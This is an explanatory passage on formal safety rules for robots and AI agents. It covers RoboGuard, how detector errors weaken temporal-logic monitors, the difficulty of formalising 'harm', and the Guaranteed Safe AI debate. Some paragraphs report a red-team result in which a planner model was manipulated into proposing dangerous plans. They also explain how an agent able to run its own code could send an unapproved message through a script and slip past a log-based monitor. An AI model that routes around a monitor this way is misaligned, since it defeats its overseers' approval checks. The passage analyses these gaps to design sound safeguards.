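RoboGuard (2025) checks the plans that a language model proposes for a robot, starting from general safety rules that people write in advance. A second language model, which the robot's user can't influence, applies these rules to the robot's map of its surroundings and writes the temporal-logic formulas. A planning program then changes the proposed plan as little as it can to satisfy them. When the developers manipulated the first language model into proposing dangerous plans, the robot carried out 92% of those plans without RoboGuard and less than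 2.5% with it. The developers report no loss of performance on safe plans.

That is a large improvement, and unlike most of the simulation experiments, the testing included deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave. The final step enforces its formulas exactly, so the remaining failures presumably come from elsewhere, such as a wrong formula or a gap in the map. Both people and language models can also leave out an "always" when they translate general rules into formulas.

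Events can be easier to label for software agents, because a log can record every command they give. Take the rule "don't send the message before a person approves it", or (not send) W approve. If all messages go through one program, that program can detect exactly when the agent sends one and whether approval has arrived. The label becomes unreliable once the agent can send messages in other ways. An agent that may run its own code could send the message from a script, and the log would show only that it ran a script. The designer then has to block the other routes or recognise what the script does, which is much harder than reading a log.

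Approval can also be a weak label. If a person clicks "approve" 200 times a day, the proposition is true each time, but the person may no longer be reading the messages.

### What a detector's mistakes do to a formula

Suppose the rule is G(not unsafe) and the detector misses 1% of unsafe states. If the agent would otherwise enter 10,000 unsafe states in a year, a shield that relies on this detector lets about 100 through, and a log based on the same detector shows none of them. Logical analysis can't find the problem, because the formula is correct and the error is in the detector.

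Perception errors are more dangerous when they cluster. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures of each pedestrian. If it misses a person in 1% of pictures, independently each time, the chance of missing someone in all ten is 1 in 10^20. If it never recognises the 1% of people who wear a certain kind of dark coat, it misses one pedestrian in a hundred in every picture. The miss rate per picture is 1% in both cases, so the designer needs the miss rate per pedestrian to assess safety.

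Timing rules can magnify small detection errors. For the rule against three consecutive steps on a bomb, the detector has to recognise the bomb at all three steps, because a single miss resets the counter. If it independently misses 1% of the time at each step, the monitor overlooks about 3% of three-step violations. For the stop-sign rule, detection errors can make the monitor report violations that did not happen. At 25 readings per second, a three-second stop consists of 75 readings. If each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly showing movement, the monitor recognises only about 47% of valid stops.

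Mistakes in an exception are easy to overlook. A false "cut-in" suspends the safe-distance rule for three seconds. At 25 readings per second, falsely detecting the start of a cut-in once per thousand readings switches the rule off about 7% of the time. Over-reporting is therefore the dangerous error for this proposition, even though it may seem cautious. Designers should work out for each proposition whether a false "yes" or a false "no" weakens the rule.

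The traffic studies contain examples of labelling errors. Bogdoll and colleagues found unexpectedly many drivers with extremely low scores for distance. In many of these cases, the recordings contained overlapping vehicle detections, which placed one car inside another. Yu and colleagues needed to know when a driver had decided to change lanes, which recordings don't show. They assumed the driver had decided to do so whenever the car moved sideways at more than 0.25 metres per second, so a car that drifted that fast would count as changing lanes.

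If a distance sensor is accurate to within half a metre, the designer can allow for the error by adding half a metre to the required gap. There is no equally simple margin for a detector that misses a car entirely.

### From distance to harm

Distance is close to the ideal label because anyone can measure it. "Standing still" is nearly as good, but it needs a threshold, which Maierhofer and colleagues set at 0.1 metres per second. "Braking without reason" takes more judgement. The motorway study defines it by comparing decelerations, which is precise but covers only the reasons the researchers anticipated and leaves out valid ones, such as braking for a deer.

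This approach stops working for "harm". G(not harmful) is as short as any rule about distance, but people disagree about which actions it forbids. For example, they disagree about whether it is harmful to tell a patient an unpleasant truth or to help a company replace its workers. More specific rules are possible, but some harmful actions will satisfy all of them. The alternative is a classifier trained on people's judgements, like the cost model in Safe RLHF.

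Disagreement between reviewers also limits how well anyone can test the classifier. Suppose two reviewers give opposite answers in 10% of cases. If each case has a correct answer, one reviewer is wrong in every disagreement, so their error rates average at least 5%. A test that treats either reviewer's answers as the truth can't establish that a classifier misses only 1% of harmful actions. If some cases have no correct answer, it isn't clear what the 1% would refer to.

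Temporal logic is still useful without a definition of harm, because it can express rules about what must happen before or after related events. An example is "After a complaint, take no further action until a person has reviewed the case." This rule relies on people to complain and to review cases, which may be more realistic than building a detector for everything that can go wrong.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

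*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach far beyond cars and robots by giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, which rest on three components. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. A world model describes how the AI system affects the world. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

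The shield for the water tank uses a formula, a model of the inflow and outflow, and a program that solves the game, all at a very small scale. The dispute is whether anything similar can work for a system that writes software, talks to millions of people and orders laboratory supplies.

Critics doubt the world model most of all. A proof about the model does not cover dangers that the model leaves out. Andrew Dickson makes this argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and considers the most serious threats, such as those involving human biology, far too complex to model in the necessary detail any time soon.

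Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be complete. The tank's model gives only ranges for the flows, which is enough for a guarantee, and a cautious model of a larger system could also use wide ranges and probabilities. This works if someone knows which parts of the world matter for the rule. That is easy to know for a water tank, but almost anything might matter for a system that can persuade people to act on its behalf. A model with ranges wide enough to cover all of that would probably rule out every useful action.

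In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) writes that today's methods either need an accurate model, need fully known dynamics or don't scale, and that these assumptions "collapse" in open-ended settings. He proposes letting the agent learn its world model and keep measuring how far to trust it. In his example, a warehouse delivery robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, but it has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use the route. A verifier that tracks how much data supports each prediction would mark the shortcut as uncertified.

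He also wants language models to write new world models as programs when the environment changes. A model checker, which searches a model for violations of a formula, would test each program and return any counterexamples, and the language model would use them to revise the program. This could catch many mistakes, but a program can pass the check and still be wrong about the warehouse. For example, if the program leaves out forklifts, the checker will find no collisions with them, and only data from the warehouse can reveal the omission.

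The paper is a serious research agenda, but it reports no experiments, so it is not evidence that anyone has solved the problem. It also lets the language model rewrite the specification when a blocked corridor makes the original task impossible, which needs a safeguard. It would be sensible to let the model change "deliver through the main corridor" but to require a person's approval before it changes "never hit a worker".

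Even with a perfect world model, people would still have to decide what to specify. Supporters can start with narrow rules whose labels people can measure, such as a maximum pressure in a chemical plant or a minimum distance between aircraft. The field's methods are already of some use for such rules. Critics can accept this and still object that nobody has yet written rules for the dangers that worry them most.
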